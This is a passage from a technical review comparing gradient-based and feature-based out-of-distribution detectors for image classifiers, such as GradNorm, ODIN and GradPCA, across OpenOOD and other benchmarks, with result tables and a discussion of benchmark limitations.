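Pretraining changed which detectors worked best. The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores, which flag images that deviate from a regular pattern of ID features, did better on the pretrained network for all three datasets. GAIA-A, which detects abnormal behaviour in the network, did worse on all three. Energy did worse on two and slightly better on CIFAR-100. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities that methods such as GAIA detect. One sentence in their paper recommends pattern-based methods for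 networks without pretraining, but this contradicts their results and is probably a slip.

The paired networks had similar accuracy but different architectures. On CIFAR, the pretrained network had 50 layers and the other had 34. On ImageNet, the pretrained network had 101 layers and the other had 50, so some of the difference on both datasets may come from the architecture. GradPCA did better with pretraining on CIFAR, as expected, but did better without it on ImageNet.

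GradPCA's performance depends on the number of components more than the theory's emphasis on a few class directions might suggest. On the ImageNet network without pretraining, raising the retained variance from 90% to 99% lowered FPR95 from 46.5% to 36.6%. On the pretrained network, the best FPR95 was 61.9%, with 95% of the variance retained, compared with 66.2% at the default of 99%.

### Whether deeper gradients add information

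On CIFAR-10, Seleznova and colleagues also ran GradPCA on weights from earlier in the network, using block 4 of the pretrained network and block 3 of the other network. Another variant applies PCA to the gradients of 5,000 individual images instead of the class means. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, in percent.

| Detector | Pretrained | CIFAR-10 only |
|---|---|---|
| GradPCA, default | 20.2 / 96.0 | 36.8 / 92.9 |
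| GradPCA, earlier block | 10.4 / 98.0 | 19.6 / 96.4 |
| GradPCA, individual gradients | 3.0 / 99.3 | 38.1 / 93.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, final features | 4.9 / 99.0 | 35.9 / 94.1 |

Using an earlier block roughly halved the FPR95 on both networks. Adding earlier layers to a gradient norm had helped little or not at all, so the direction of the gradients in earlier layers seems more useful than their size. On the network without pretraining, the earlier block also clearly beat nearest neighbours on the final features. It did not on the pretrained network, where PCA on individual gradients had the lowest FPR95.

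The best block differed between the two networks, and Seleznova and colleagues give no rule for choosing it without OOD data. The comparison covers only CIFAR-10, whose small number of classes keeps memory use manageable.

These results show that deeper gradients can outperform the final features and the outputs, but not that the improvement comes from backpropagation. A gradient from block 3 contains the activations that enter that block, and those activations may already separate ID from OOD images. The nearest-neighbour tests by Wu and colleagues have the same limitation, because they compare gradients from every layer with features from only one.

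The layer-by-layer formula for the kernel suggests testing the same detector with only the activation products, leaving out the products of the backpropagated errors. If this version performed as well, the backward pass would be unnecessary. Neither paper reports this comparison.

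## How gradient detectors rank in shared benchmarks

Researchers who propose a detector choose the network, the OOD sets and the settings for the competing detectors. Most of Huang and colleagues' evidence for GradNorm, for example, comes from one ResNetv2 and four OOD sets. A shared benchmark fixes these choices in advance and runs every detector under the same rules.

OpenOOD is the best-known shared benchmark. Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5 in 2023 with results for nearly 40 methods, including ODIN and GradNorm. Many detectors have appeared since, but researchers still use its datasets and often reprint its results.

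### The OpenOOD protocol

OpenOOD uses four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1k and its 200-class subset, ImageNet-200. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet three times on each of the three smaller datasets and used a public ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1k.

The CIFAR benchmarks divide OOD sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by what the images show. ImageNet's classes are too diverse for that, so its benchmark groups OOD sets by how well detectors did on them. The near-OOD group contains NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21k collection. The far-OOD group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Detectors therefore score lower on ImageNet's near-OOD sets partly because those sets were placed in the group for being harder.

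Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places for the CIFAR tests. They also left out the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images used in the ODIN experiments, because resizing artefacts make them too easy to detect.

OpenOOD criticises earlier work, including the ODIN paper, for tuning detectors on test data. It instead sets aside OOD images for validation and keeps the settings that give the best AUROC on them. The validation images are 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes for CIFAR, and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for ImageNet. Their classes do not occur in the OOD test sets, although the images come from the same collection as one of those sets.

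### ODIN and GradNorm in the 2023 results

Each cell gives the AUROC in percent for near-OOD and then far-OOD images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Largest logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
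| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 / 57.6 | 70.1 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 84.3 | 73.0 / 90.3 |

On near-OOD images, ODIN and GradNorm both scored below MSP with all four ID datasets. On far-OOD images, ODIN beat MSP with every ID dataset except CIFAR-10, while GradNorm beat it only with ImageNet-1k. In that ImageNet-1k test, GradNorm ranked sixth of 19 post-hoc detectors, well behind ASH (95.7%) and ReAct (93.7%). With CIFAR-10, GradNorm ranked second to last of 20 on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

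The table also allows a rough estimate of what ODIN's perturbation contributed. Without the perturbation, ODIN is the same as MSP at T = 1, and at a high temperature it ranks inputs by roughly the top logit minus the average logit. The average logit should be close to zero in these networks. The entries of p − y add up to zero, so the last-layer gradient (p − y)hᵀ never changes the average row of W, while weight decay gradually shrinks that row towards zero. At a high temperature, ODIN without its perturbation should therefore give nearly the same ranking as the largest logit.

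On CIFAR-10 near-OOD images, the two temperature extremes scored 88.0% and 87.5%, and a mild temperature chosen for calibration scored 88.1%. ODIN scored 82.9%, which suggests that the perturbation lowered its score by about five points. The same comparison suggests a drop of about three points on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-200, the perturbation seems to have lowered the score by two or three points on near-OOD images and raised it by less than one point on far-OOD images. OpenOOD keeps the settings that score best on the validation images, so either its search did not include an ε of zero (no perturbation) or results on those images did not predict results on the test sets well.

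The difference is larger in FPR95. In the OpenOOD results that Park and colleagues reprint, ODIN's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 63.8%, compared with 37.2% for MSP.

### How the OOD sets affect ODIN's rank

ODIN does better in *DAVIS*, a 2026 paper that introduces a feature-based detector and reruns ODIN and GradNorm for comparison. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN averaged 84.0% AUROC over six far-OOD sets, compared with 83.3% for energy and 74.0% for MSP.

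ODIN's lead over energy depends on two of the six OOD sets, resized LSUN and iSUN, which both consist of shrunken photographs. On the other four, energy averaged 82.2% and ODIN 80.9%, so the choice of sets alone can reverse their order. Zhang and colleagues excluded resized LSUN, among other sets.

In ImageNet tests by Seleznova and colleagues, ODIN also scored about 1.3 AUROC points below energy on each of two ResNetV2 models, with 66.3% on the pretrained one and 82.6% on the one without pretraining.

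### GradNorm on different networks

The next table shows GradNorm's AUROC, in percent, across datasets and architectures. Swin-B is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network with design features taken from transformers. The near-OOD results for ImageNet are averages over SSB-hard and NINCO.

| ID data | Network | Source | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | MSP, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
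| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | OpenOOD | 54.9 | 57.6 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | OpenOOD | 70.1 | 69.1 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-1k | ResNet-50 | OpenOOD | 73.0 | 90.3 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet-1k | ResNet-50 | *DAVIS* | 73.0 | 88.2 | 83.0 |
| ImageNet-1k | ConvNeXt-B | *DAVIS* | 42.2 | 39.6 | 74.3 |
| ImageNet-1k | Swin-B | *DAVIS* | 29.7 | 82.2 | 81.8 |

The two sources' results for ResNet-50 match closely. On ConvNeXt-B, GradNorm was worse than chance in both groups and had the lowest far-OOD score. ConvNeXt-B is convolutional, so GradNorm's performance does not simply depend on whether a network is convolutional or a transformer. Its far-OOD AUROC also varied among other convolutional networks, from only 54.8% on EfficientNet-B0 to 86.3% on DenseNet-121 and 88.8% on MobileNet-V2.

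The Swin-B results need checking. GradNorm scored more than 50 points lower on near-OOD images than on far-OOD images, while a nearest-neighbour detector scored only about 10 points lower. The near-OOD results for MSP and energy are also identical to the last digit, which is probably a copying error.

ODIN also did worse on the newer networks, with a far-OOD AUROC of 87.7% on ResNet-50, 59.0% on ConvNeXt-B and 46.4% on Swin-B. Energy scored 87.0%, 87.3% and 62.5% on the same networks, so uninformative logits alone do not explain ODIN's failure on ConvNeXt-B. The tests covered only the complete detector, so they do not show whether the perturbation caused the drop.

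### Why GradNorm collapses

On CIFAR-10, the output factor should have worked about as well as MSP, so the feature factor ‖h‖₁ is almost certainly the cause of the poor result. Most predictions are confident, so the output factor is close to its maximum for most images, and the length of the feature vector largely determines the ranking. If OOD images have feature vectors about as long as those of ID images, the product's detection performance falls towards chance.

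The normalisation tests by Park and colleagues provide indirect support. Removing feature length entirely helped MSP on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-200 it reduced the energy score's AUROC from 87.5% to 64.9% and left MSP almost unchanged. Feature length seems more useful on the larger dataset, at least for scores that depend on the absolute level of the logits.

However, GradNorm does not always fail on CIFAR-10. In *DAVIS*, it reached an average far-OOD AUROC of 93.5% on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 36 points higher than in OpenOOD. Both tests include SVHN, Textures and Places. GradNorm must have averaged at least 87.0% on these three sets in *DAVIS*, even if it scored 100% on the other three. In OpenOOD, where the only other set is MNIST, it can have averaged at most 76.7% on them. The choice of OOD sets therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Differences in training are the most likely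 explanation, since the two sources agree on ResNet-50.

*DAVIS* attributes the ConvNeXt-B results to greater overlap between ID and OOD features, caused by newer networks' use of layer normalisation and activation functions smoother than ReLU. Layer normalisation affects GradNorm particularly directly because it shifts and rescales the entries of each feature vector to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which gives every vector the same Euclidean length. ConvNeXt applies this step just before the last layer, with only a learned scale and shift for each feature in between.

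The L1 norm can still vary after this step. The vectors (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) both have mean 0 and variance 1, but their L1 norms are 4 and about 3.5. The second norm is smaller because one feature dominates the vector. If ID images strongly activate a few features typical of their class, the feature factor will tend to rank them below OOD images, which is the reverse of what the detector needs.

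The output factor can also fail. Label smoothing, a common part of newer training recipes, trains the network to give every wrong class a small probability. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives an ID image a top probability of 0.90 and spreads the rest evenly. Its L1 distance from uniform is 1.80. An OOD image that gets a probability of 0.05 for each of 20 classes has a distance of 1.96. The output factor is therefore higher for the OOD image, wrongly marking it as more likely to be ID, while MSP ranks the two correctly. *DAVIS* gives results only for the product, so either factor or both could be the cause on ConvNeXt-B.

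Detector performance depends on the training recipe, even when the architecture stays the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors, including ODIN and GradNorm, on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. Average OOD detection improved with classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the standard recipe, and then declined slightly. Networks trained with strong regularisation, such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend training images, had more compressed and sparser features and a narrower range of top logits. This increased the overlap between ID and OOD images. No detector was best across all recipes.

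### Familiar classes that look different

OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" test, which adds unusual images of known classes to the ID test set. For ImageNet, these include corrupted photographs, drawings and other artistic renditions, and a newer collection of photographs.

GradNorm's near-OOD performance dropped less than MSP's when the ID images were not all clean and typical. On ImageNet-1k, its near-OOD AUROC fell from 73.0% to 62.7%, while MSP's fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. On far-OOD images, GradNorm scored 83.5% and MSP 72.3%. GradNorm's poor near-OOD ranking in the standard test therefore depends partly on the ID images being clean and typical.

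### Computing cost

A detector's running time depends largely on how many passes it makes through the network. Backpropagating to the pixels takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, and computing the weight gradients along the way adds roughly the same amount again.

| Detector | Passes per image | Approximate cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, energy | Forward | 1 |
| GradNorm or GradOrth, closed form | Forward | 1 |
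| ODIN | Forward, backward to the pixels, forward | 3 |
| Gradient of all weights | Forward, backward with weight gradients | 3, plus the projection |

The estimate for ODIN matches the running time that Gu and colleagues measured.

For a ResNet-50, GradNorm's closed form adds almost no computation to the forward pass, which takes about four billion multiplications. Computing the last-layer gradient explicitly is slower because deep-learning software normally sums the weight gradients of all images in a batch, so a simple implementation has to process images one at a time. ODIN avoids this problem because each image has its own pixels and therefore its own input gradient.

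A detector can be slow even if it uses only the forward pass. An exact nearest-neighbour search over ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 2.5 billion multiplications per test image, more than half as many as the forward pass, and the stored features occupy about 10 GB. Zhang and colleagues list nearest neighbours among the methods that can be orders of magnitude slower than simple scores, and Park and colleagues also measured a high computational overhead on ImageNet.

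### Limits of the rankings

Each OpenOOD group contains only two to four OOD sets, so one unusual set can change how the detectors rank. For example, *DAVIS* adds ImageNet-O to its near-OOD tests. Zhang and colleagues warn that this set is biased because its creators selected images that fool a ResNet-50 with MSP. On that network, MSP had an FPR95 of 100% and an AUROC of 28.6%. Some far-OOD sets still contain ID objects, as Bitterwolf and colleagues found for Textures. Tests on photographs can also miss simple failures. In one test by Bitterwolf and colleagues with synthetic images, the Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer accepted 80.8% of grey images as ID but no black ones.

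The benchmarks also tune detectors differently. OpenOOD tunes on real OOD images, while the *DAVIS* tests avoid them. Mondal and colleagues found that the choice of tuning set affects results, so ODIN's rank may partly depend on how each benchmark tuned it.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of a tuned detector's gain carries over to an unfamiliar OOD set. They fitted each detector on half of an OOD set and tested it on the other half, then fitted it on other OOD sets and repeated the test. For a linear detector trained on CIFAR-100 features, the AUROC fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% of an untuned score. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation set did not inflate the AUROC in this way.

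Their experiments used scores derived from the Mahalanobis distance, and ODIN has two settings instead of one. The result is still encouraging for OpenOOD's way of tuning simple detectors. It gives more reason for caution about detectors such as Lee and AlRegib's, which trains a small network on gradients from the same OOD sets it is tested on.

Several tables also mix new results with copied ones. *DAVIS* copies some baseline results from an earlier paper, including those for the largest-logit score. On ConvNeXt-B, that score has an AUROC of 72.3%, while the energy score, which *DAVIS* reran, has 87.3%. On ResNet-50, the two scores differ by less than half a point, so the copied ConvNeXt-B result may come from a different set of weights.

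*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs of 53.8% and 58.6% for GradNorm on CIFAR-10. The means differ from OpenOOD's by about a point, but the standard deviations, 0.98 and 3.22, are identical. The paper also lists identical results for the NPOS detector on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. At least some of these figures were therefore probably copied, so their agreement with OpenOOD is weak evidence that GradNorm's failure on CIFAR-10 is reproducible.

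The shared tests also cover few gradient methods. OpenOOD, *DAVIS* and the study by Krumpl and colleagues all include ODIN and GradNorm, but none includes GradOrth or a full-gradient detector. *DAVIS* omits GradOrth because it had no official code and too little detail to reproduce its results. All three also omit the score that multiplies the feature norm by energy, which Igoe and colleagues used to show that GradNorm's ImageNet results did not require a gradient.
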